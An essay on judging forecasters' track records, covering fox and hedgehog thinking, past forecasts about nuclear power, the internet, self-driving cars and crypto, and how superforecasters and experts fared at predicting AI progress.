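Gardner and Tetlock accept that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the correct predictions of surprising events. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), they reply that hedgehogs also raise many false alarms, and that whether the successes justify the false alarms is a value judgment. Tetlock also tried giving extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true, but according to LeCompte, no reasonable amount of credit closed the gap with foxes. *Philip Tetlock's Long Now Talk* reports that foxes made extreme predictions less often but were better calibrated when they did.

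The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs because he thought their real strength lay in conditional forecasts, such as "if the government adopts this policy, expect that outcome", which Tetlock's study did not capture. Gardner and Tetlock replied that such forecasts are very hard to score, because forecasters can always insist that nobody carried out the policy as they meant it. They also knew of almost no evidence that experts predict policy changes any better than other events. Still, they thought Cochrane's idea deserved a test. Conditional forecasts matter for technology, where many predictions depend on a condition such as cheap capital or light regulation. For example, a skeptic who said that an industry would shrink without subsidies is not wrong if it grows while the subsidies continue.

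### Does a hedgehog stay a hedgehog?

The scale can help a listener judge a commentator on a new subject only if thinking style persists when the subject changes. The questionnaire is built on that assumption, since most of its items are about general habits. In the tournament, open-minded thinking predicted accuracy across many political and economic questions, which slightly supports the assumption.

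But the same person may think differently about different subjects. Hedgehogs forecast worse on the subjects they knew best, which suggests that knowledge or personal investment makes people think more like hedgehogs. A biologist might be rigid about genetics, where their reputation is at stake, but open-minded about robots. Fame may also have this effect. If audiences reward commentators for repeating one message, someone who built a good record as a fox could become a hedgehog once that record makes them famous.

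### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of Tetlock's questions concerned the next five years or less, but he also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to look 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They did not measure who was a fox and who was a hedgehog, but they could compare specialists with other well-informed people.

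Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better at forecasting it, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the others (lower is better). Specialists in borders had no advantage in forecasting border changes, scoring 0.097 compared with 0.092 for the others. The proliferation specialists also lost very little accuracy when forecasting further ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the researchers' reply to commentators, compares pairs of cases, one that happened and one that did not, and reports how often forecasters gave the higher probability to the one that happened. The proliferation specialists did so for 98% of pairs over five years and 97% over 25 years, while the others fell from 93% to 89%.

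One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggests that expertise helps when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know what they are. Borders change for many reasons, so knowing about one dispute helps little in forecasting the next. If Treisman is right, expertise in AI may help more with some questions than others. Engineers might forecast chip supply well for years ahead but have no advantage in forecasting how voters will react to lost jobs.

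The researchers conclude that the better proliferation forecasters were more likely to be "eclectic foxes" than hedgehogs who applied a single theory, neorealism, which implies that threatened states will seek their own bombs if they can. The figures in the reply support this only weakly. Non-specialists overestimated the risk by about four percentage points more than specialists did for the eight states that the theory would flag and that never openly went nuclear. But they also overestimated it by four points more for 12 other places that the theory would not flag, so they may simply have known less.

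The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. People who saw a high risk of proliferation were no more likely than others to see a high risk of nuclear war, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15. If general pessimism were driving their estimates, the two would have been clearly linked, because the dangers are so closely related. With only 34 people, a modest link could have gone undetected, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone who is pessimistic about one subject will be pessimistic about another.

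Proliferation specialists put the risk of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened. If one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). A single rare event can reverse a ranking like this, so a good record on ordinary questions is only limited evidence that a forecaster's estimate of a catastrophe is accurate.

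The 25-year study has other acknowledged weaknesses. Participants judged about one country a minute and could not give any probability between 0 and 10%, although most of the events were unlikely. Only three countries openly became nuclear powers. The result is a good reason to doubt that expertise never helps, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

### From politics to technology

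Tetlock's experts forecast politics and economics, and none of the studies discussed here placed technology commentators on his fox-hedgehog scale and then checked their forecasts about AI, so the results there might differ. Leech and Yagudin thought, with only 40% confidence, that machine learning may reward expertise enough to justify recruiting its practitioners as forecasters. If so, a hedgehog who knows the field well could be more accurate on technical questions than a fox who doesn't.

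Researchers could test this directly by giving commentators the questionnaire, then scoring their numerical forecasts on several technologies, including AI. If thinking style had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, they would need about 85 commentators for an 80% chance of detecting it. For commentators who refuse to take part, researchers could look for signs of the two styles in old columns, such as how often the writer says "however". The people who rate those columns should not know how the predictions turned out, because they might be tempted to call someone a hedgehog for having been wrong.

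## What decided the forecasts about nuclear power, the internet, self-driving cars and crypto?

Arguments about AI that cite old technology forecasts usually use ones about nuclear power, the internet, self-driving cars or crypto. Different factors determined whether those forecasts were right. Nuclear power depended on the cost of reactors and the demand for electricity. The internet spread because people found it useful, even while internet shares crashed. Self-driving cars were late because of rare, dangerous situations, and crypto attracted far more investors than people who used it to buy things. A forecaster's record on one of these technologies therefore helps predict their accuracy about AI to the extent that both forecasts depend on the same factor.

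### Nuclear power: cost and demand

In 1962, forecasters expected the United States to have 40 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 1980. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, show how that forecast changed:

| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 |
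|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capacity expected in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 132 | 102 |

The country had about 52 GW in 1980, so the forecast made 18 years ahead was much closer than the one made six years ahead. As utilities ordered more reactors, forecasters extended the trend. Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government body then in charge of nuclear power, kept raising its estimates. The top of each range tended to become the bottom of the next.

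Longer-range forecasts missed by even more. In 1972, the AEC expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The country had 99 GW in 1994 and about the same in 2000. Goodman and Krymm's main estimate for the world in 2000 was 3,600 GW, roughly ten times the actual figure.

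Utilities did not even finish all the reactors they had ordered. In March 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission counted 207 US units operating, under construction or on order, with a total capacity of 198 GW. The country ended up with about half that capacity.

Forecasts for nuclear power were too high partly because forecasters expected electricity use to keep growing by 7% or 8% a year. At 7%, it would grow more than fivefold in 25 years, whereas at 3% it would only double. When growth slowed in the mid-1970s, utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind. Construction also cost more than expected. Westinghouse and General Electric had sold early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large overruns, but later forecasters mostly ignored this warning.

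Regulation mattered too. The stricter rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island kept some plants out of service for long periods. But people often exaggerate the accident's effect. It can't have started the decline, because US utilities placed their last reactor order of that era in 1978.

The reactors themselves worked. In 1993 they supplied 21% of US electricity and were running more reliably than in the 1980s. A nuclear skeptic would have been right to predict that reactors would cost too much, but wrong to predict that they would fail technically.

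Goodman and Krymm had good reasons to be optimistic. After oil prices quadrupled, they estimated that nuclear fuel would cost 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil, and that the savings would cover the higher construction cost within four years. They also listed financing, licensing and public attitudes as obstacles, but said that several of these could not yet be quantified. Although they had noticed that forecasts depended on "the optimism of the forecaster", they overestimated nuclear capacity tenfold.

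Later forecasters were more cautious, with mixed results. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Power Generation and Fuel Cycle Report 1996* projected that the United States would have between 64 and 101 GW of nuclear capacity in 2015, and actual capacity was near the top of that range. A 2002 projection in Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing* was that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity would fall from 16% in 1999 to 12% in 2020. The actual share in 2020 was about 10%.

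### The internet: use and share prices

In February 1995, the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll wrote in Newsweek that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper", according to Elon University's collection of early internet predictions. He also dismissed online shopping because the internet had no salespeople and no trustworthy way to send money. Stoll described 1995 fairly accurately, but he treated the lack of a payment system as permanent when companies were already working on one. Online sales made up 17.1% of US retail sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

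Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrongly predicted in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. One of his reasons, quoted by Elon University, was that flat monthly fees could not pay for the capacity that growth would require. Investors paid for it instead, financing more fiber-optic cable than the traffic needed, and several of the companies that laid it went bankrupt. Metcalfe knew more about computer networks than almost anyone, but his forecast also depended on how investors would behave.

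The economist Paul Krugman wrote in June 1998 that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because most people have nothing to say to each other. He added that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. Snopes traces the passage to the magazine Red Herring and quotes Krugman admitting he was wrong.

BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* calls Krugman's first claim completely wrong and his second more interesting. Krugman made a similar argument 25 years after his prediction, citing official figures that show only a modest, short-lived rise in productivity growth from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. He acknowledged that the figures leave out benefits such as free music online, but doubted that these uncounted benefits were larger than those of earlier inventions. The figures are good evidence against the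 claim that the internet would transform productivity. They don't show that its effect was as small as the fax machine's, because he gave no estimate for the fax machine.

The boosters' forecasts are easier to score because many included dollar amounts. *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000) reports forecasts of US online retail sales by the research firms Forrester and Jupiter. The table adds two from Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* and *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales*. The outcomes come from the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004*, with the figure for 2000 calculated from its growth rate.

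| Forecaster | Made in | For | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 1997 | 2000 | 7.2 | 28 |
| Jupiter | 1997 | 2000 | 15.6 | 28 |
| Forrester | 1999 | 2004 | 184 | 71 |
| Forrester | 2000 | 2003 | 143.8 | 57 |
| Jupiter | 2000 | 2003 | 86.3 | 57 |
| Forrester | 2000 | 2005 | 269 | 88 |

Forrester's first forecast was about a quarter of the outcome, and its later ones were two and a half to three times the outcome. Different definitions explain some of the overestimation. In August 2000, Forrester expected sales of $38.8 billion for the year, about 40% more than the Census figure, so it was probably counting more kinds of purchases. But even if we raise the 2004 outcome by 40%, the forecast was almost twice as high. Both firms underestimated online shopping in 1997 and overestimated it three years later, so the direction of a firm's first miss did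 not predict the direction of its next one, even for the same technology.

A forecast can also look right only because the measured outcome includes more than the forecast did. Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998) reported Forrester's 1998 prediction that US businesses would trade $1.3 trillion online by 2003. The Census Bureau's total for 2003 was about $1.6 trillion, but it included private networks for exchanging orders, which accounted for 85% of most wholesalers' online sales. Forrester's forecast was about trade on the internet.

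Internet stock prices fell while online shopping grew. The Nasdaq index, which contained many internet companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. The online share of US retail sales doubled from 0.6% in late 1999 to 1.2% in late 2001 and reached 1.8% by the third quarter of 2003, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). A skeptic in 1999 could therefore have been right that internet stocks would crash but wrong that shoppers would go back to stores.

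Boosters confused the two as well. Hanson's mailing-list reply *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K* (2000) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in May 2000 questioned Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine by citing the stock market value of Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. Bostrom was right that the internet mattered more than the fax machine, but Cisco's shares lost over 80% of their value in the next two and a half years.

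### Self-driving cars: the rare cases

Car and technology companies promised full autonomy by specific dates. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing services by 2021. That October, Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture in 2022, and Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with a few cars in one city, each with an employee inside.

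Some skeptics did better. In January 2017, Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself anywhere in any conditions, and the next several years supported that view. A year later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their pickup and drop-off points in a major US city, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks's date looks far too late, even though remote staff sometimes help Waymo's cars.

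By September 2026, Waymo was offering driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its coverage, across five areas, within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In September, Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives have no passenger in the car, so the service could be popular and still struggle to make money.

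Demonstrations of self-driving cars made the remaining problem look smaller than it was. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles will complete 99% of ten-mile demonstrations without one. But a fleet of such cars driving a million miles a day would make 1,000 of these mistakes in that day.

Proving that a car is safe also takes a great deal of driving. US drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, then

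chance of no deaths = e^(−miles driven / 100 million)

Self-driving cars that were as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of going 300 million miles without a death. A company would therefore need about that many miles without a death to be reasonably confident that its cars were safer. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Companies can learn faster from simulators and minor crashes, but neither fully replaces experience of the worst cases.

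A single rare case can also end a company's service. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year.

### Crypto: buyers but few shoppers

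Both sides made confident predictions about Bitcoin's price. In 2014, the venture investor Tim Draper predicted that Bitcoin would reach $10,000 within three years, and it did. In 2018 he predicted that it would reach $250,000 by 2022, but Bitcoin ended that year below $17,000. The economist Kenneth Rogoff said in March 2018 that Bitcoin was much more likely to be worth $100 than $100,000 in ten years. It passed $100,000 in December 2024.

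Bitcoin's price depended mainly on whether new buyers kept arriving, which had little to do with whether people used it for payments. Jack Dorsey, who then ran Twitter and the payments company Square, said in 2018 that Bitcoin would become the world's single currency, probably within about ten years. With little more than a year left, that is nowhere near happening. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and required businesses to accept it, but dropped that requirement in 2025.

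Critics who warned of fraud in crypto were right about some very large companies. In November 2023, a year after the exchange FTX collapsed, a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. But fraud at an exchange is weak evidence about whether the technology is useful.

Whether crypto is useful is only partly settled, because people inside the industry disagree about what it is for. Breitman, who co-founded the crypto project Tezos, says in *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party* (2023) that its main value is as a store of wealth that governments can't censor. The crypto analyst Noelle Acheson wrote in 2023 that the technology's effects were real but were not what promoters had tried to sell. Anyone who predicted that crypto would replace cards and banks has been wrong so far, as was anyone who predicted that nobody would find a use for it.

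### Are some technologies easier to forecast?

Studies of larger sets of forecasts suggest that accuracy depends heavily on how far ahead the forecasts look and on the kind of technology. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

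They counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span. Ford's five-year promise, for example, would have had a margin of a year and a half either way. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that this rule gave success rates of 38% to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them a wider margin.

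Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. This fits the history of self-driving cars, where engineers were right that the cars would work but wrong about the date. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasters in general overestimated the time required as often as they underestimated it, so the delay in self-driving cars doesn't mean that every technology will be late.

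Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in a list of 100 innovations that two futurists published in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication came true by 2000, compared with under about 50% in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

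A good record in computing may therefore be due more to the field than to the forecaster's skill. The same kind of trend may help forecasts about the power of AI systems, but it probably won't help forecasts about what hospitals or courts will do with them.

A forecast's measured accuracy depends as much on the definition of success as on the field. Kott and Perconti asked ten experts to judge 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as quite high. Accuracy differed sharply between technologies that handle information and those that act physically on a target. But a forecast counted as true if any developed country had tested a working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. By a similar standard, the 2016 promises of driverless cars had already come true in 2015, when Waymo carried a passenger on public roads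 without a driver.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* is skeptical of all of this research. It found that most old forecasts were vague, gave no probabilities and had no simple baseline for comparison. It is also unconvinced by Fye and colleagues' comparison with random guesses, and it describes odd judgments in a follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned from one of those researchers. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that certain ground stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972.

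So the exact percentages deserve little weight. The finding that short-term forecasts are more accurate than long-term ones is more reliable, because it agrees with the tournament evidence and with common sense. The advantage of computing forecasts is less certain, since forecasters in that field may have made easier predictions.

### Where AI resembles the other four

AI shares something with all four technologies, but different forecasts about it share different things.

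| Factor | Nuclear power | Internet | Self-driving cars | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical construction | Decisive | Cables, which investors overbuilt | Fleets, city by city | Minor | Large for data centers, small for new software |
| Regulation | Heavy | Light | Permits to operate | Uneven | Light for chatbots, heavy in medicine and aviation |
| Safety in rare cases | Important | Minor | Decisive | Minor | Decisive where nobody checks the output |
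| Speed of feedback | Years per plant | Days | Fast in simulators, slow for deaths | Instant for prices, slow for usefulness | Days for test scores, years for economic effects |
| Usefulness to ordinary users | Same electricity as before | Decisive | High where available | Decisive for payments | Decisive for sales, irrelevant to test scores |
| Investor enthusiasm | Minor | Decisive for share prices | Kept companies going after missed dates | Decisive for prices | Pays for data centers and affects share prices |

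Whether AI is more like nuclear power or the internet depends on the forecast. A forecast about how many data centers companies will build by 2030 resembles the nuclear forecasts because it depends on construction costs, electricity supply and whether demand keeps growing at its recent rate. A forecast that people will use AI to write emails resembles the early forecasts about internet use because trying it is cheap and mistakes are usually easy to fix.

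### Testing whether a record is relevant

This suggests that a listener can judge how relevant someone's record on an earlier technology is to their AI forecast by comparing what decided the earlier outcome with what will decide the new one. The more the two overlap, the more informative the record is.

We can make this more precise with a simple model. Suppose that forecasters differ in how well they judge each factor, and that skill at judging one factor is unrelated to skill at judging another. For each forecast, we estimate how much of the difference in people's accuracy comes from each factor. The correlation between their true skill on the two forecasts is then

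correlation = sum over all factors of √(share in the first forecast × share in the second)

The shares below are invented, to illustrate one pair of forecasts that passes the test and one that fails it.

| Factor | Self-driving deadlines | AI in safety-critical work | Crypto's usefulness | AI benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in rare cases | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Regulation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
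| Cost of running a fleet | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust among staff | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Appeal to ordinary users | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Investor enthusiasm | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Technical progress | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

For self-driving deadlines and AI in safety-critical work, the correlation is √(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.75. For crypto's usefulness and AI benchmark scores, it is √(0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14. The earlier commentator who scored two standard deviations above average on four calls has about a 74% chance of being better than average on the new subject if the correlation is 0.75, and about a 55% chance if it is 0.14. General forecasting skill, which the model leaves out, would raise both figures somewhat.

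A forecaster's record on self-driving cars can help in judging their forecasts about AI. Suppose a booster says that by 2030 many hospitals will let AI systems set drug doses without a doctor's approval. The main obstacle is likely to be rare errors that kill patients, followed by regulators' reaction to them. Someone who said in 2016 that driverless cars would miss their deadlines because test drives seldom include the deadliest situations was right about a very similar problem, so their doubts about the 2030 date deserve extra weight. A booster who confidently promised robotaxis by 2020 deserves less trust on this question.

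The same record gives little support to a claim that hospitals will never use AI this way, because robotaxis did eventually arrive. If Brooks says such uses are decades away, his prediction of 2032 should make us somewhat less confident in his judgment. The two cases also differ because a hospital can benefit from an AI system while a doctor checks every dose, whereas a robotaxi with a safety driver saves no wages. AI might therefore spread through hospitals long before it works there unsupervised, so forecasts about supervised use need a different comparison.

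The pair in which a track record doesn't carry over is crypto and AI benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to compare AI models. Companies can raise benchmark scores with better training methods and more computing power, even if no customer wants the result. Bitcoin's software mostly did what its designers intended, but few people preferred it to a bank card. A critic who saw this in 2018 showed good judgment about customers, which doesn't help predict how many math problems a model will solve next year. Breitman calls crypto and AI "basically unrelated fields", which seems right for this purpose.

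A track record in crypto can still be relevant to other forecasts about AI. Acheson compared the excitement about AI in 2023 with the earlier excitement about crypto, focusing on exaggerated promises and easy funding. A critic who correctly predicted that crypto start-ups would run out of willing investors is somewhat more likely to be right about funding for AI start-ups. Metcalfe thought customers' fees could not pay for the internet's growth, but he did not foresee that investors would cover the gap. Investors could also cover a similar gap for data centers.

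People often skip this test. Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds* describes how people passed around Krugman's prediction about the internet in 2013 to discredit his skepticism about Bitcoin. But he had been wrong about how much people wanted to communicate, which has little to do with whether a new currency will keep its value.

The test is easy to abuse, because a vague factor fits any pair of technologies. "Hype" affected all four, so anybody who was right about one could claim that the record applies to AI. A useful factor must be specific enough that it could have proved false, such as "regulators will refuse permits after the first death", and the forecaster must have named it beforehand. Someone who said that driverless cars would fail because passengers would refuse to ride in them was right about the missed deadlines for the wrong reason, and has shown no special insight into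 rare errors.

Before looking up who was right about the earlier technology, listeners can write down what they think will decide the AI forecast. Otherwise they will probably choose the factor that favors the person they already agree with.

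## Have forecasters with strong records elsewhere been accurate about AI?

Superforecasters earned their title by accurately forecasting political and economic questions, so their forecasts about AI are a fairly direct test of whether accuracy carries over to a new technology. In 2022, both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. By 2026, the superforecasters' forecasts had largely caught up with the experts', and on a few questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do.

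### The 2022 tournament

The main evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered questions about threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They discussed the questions in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could earn money for being accurate and for persuading others.

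A post that Hadshar wrote with FRI lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts as participants, but its table of AI risk forecasts includes 88 superforecasters. The post almost certainly swaps the two numbers, which would mean that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. Three were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned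 to the actual outcome, according to FRI.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four tests, but they still thought that something else would probably happen. To see how strongly the results favor them, we can divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each test and multiply the four ratios:

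odds = (21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

The four tests were not independent. All of them depended on whether language models would improve quickly, and anybody who underestimated that would have been wrong about every one. If the tests had been independent, a listener who started with even odds on which group was the better judge of AI progress should now be 98% sure that it was the experts. If they were as closely linked as the crypto calls in the earlier example, they would count as about 1.2 independent questions. The odds would be about 3.4 to 1, and the listener should be 77% sure.

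Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI tests, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate. A forecaster's average score over the whole tournament is therefore weak evidence of how well they understood AI.

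Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who is more accurate than 84% of the others. Someone using these forecasts in 2022 would have gained much more by combining many people's forecasts than by choosing between a typical superforecaster and a typical expert. But even the median was not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

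### Did the experts know more or just expect more?

Experts in climate technology were also more optimistic than superforecasters, and this made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000.

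In all six comparisons, the specialists expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate than the superforecasters when the technology moved faster than everyone expected, and less accurate when it moved more slowly. We would see the same pattern if specialists were optimistic about their own fields but had no better insight than anyone else. Such optimism would not be surprising, because people tend to choose careers in technologies they believe in.

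The size of the gap on the AI tests is also consistent with the experts generally giving higher odds than the superforecasters. On each test, the experts' odds were between 2.7 and 4.3 times the superforecasters'. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have multiplied the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 on every test and given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, about the same as the experts did.

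FRI's recruitment may have strengthened this lean. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people expect powerful AI soon, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers raised this in the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, along with the dropout rates, which were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

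However, the same results could also reflect real insight. AI experts may have seen that larger models kept getting better, while climate experts had no comparable trend. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need AI milestones that were not reached, to see whether experts had predicted that. FRI's summary includes none. The six comparisons are also closer to three independent ones, because the AI tests were so closely linked, and a forecaster with no lean would have a one in eight chance of being too optimistic on all three. The tournament is therefore good evidence that AI experts were more accurate about AI tests in 2022, but weak evidence that they were more accurate because they knew more.

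### Earlier misses

Forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on several benchmarks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% in June 2022 and about 52% in June 2025. It reached 50% in June 2022, almost three years early, and nearly 70% a year later. They overestimated progress on another benchmark, which tests whether image recognition software can cope with pictures altered to fool it.

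The MATH result came out while the 2022 tournament was still running, so participants could have taken it into account, but they still gave low probabilities to the scores that followed. They probably saw a single surprise more as luck than as the start of a trend.

Open Philanthropy also studied a cash-prize tournament about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks, but the pattern was different for other measures.

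AI researchers have a mixed record of predicting progress in AI. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with what AI could do in 2023 and concluded that, overall, the researchers had got it "just right". Their answers to longer-range questions have been much less stable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys held one year apart. Rewording the question can move that date by 10 to 15 years.

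### Eighteen months of surprises

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares forecasts made since early 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and was accused of believing company leaders' hype. For each measure, he asks whether AI progressed faster or slower than he, superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders had predicted.

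Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular FRI survey that Todd joined in August 2025. The table gives some of his comparisons. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are benchmarks of very hard math and programming problems. The time horizon, measured by the evaluation group METR, is the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

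| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

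Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, according to Todd. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd rates himself as better than most. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, but two were far too low. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon seemed on track in October, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

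Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure the new trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread benchmark scores. Low scores tend to grow by a multiple rather than a fixed amount, so if a model has gone from 2% to 4%, a later rise from 10% to 20% is more likely than one from 10% to 12%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes. Somebody with a good record in politics, where big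 changes are rare, could easily make the same mistakes.

### How far to discount company leaders' dates

Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

Todd's loose test makes the leaders look more accurate than a strict one would. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, a six-month forecast can miss by less than two months. If a leader's six-month predictions always took a year to come true, they would all pass Todd's test and fail the 30% rule. Todd's test may be more useful to someone deciding whether to prepare for a new AI capability, because being six months late matters little, but the strict test is better for someone who has to sign a contract based on the promised date.

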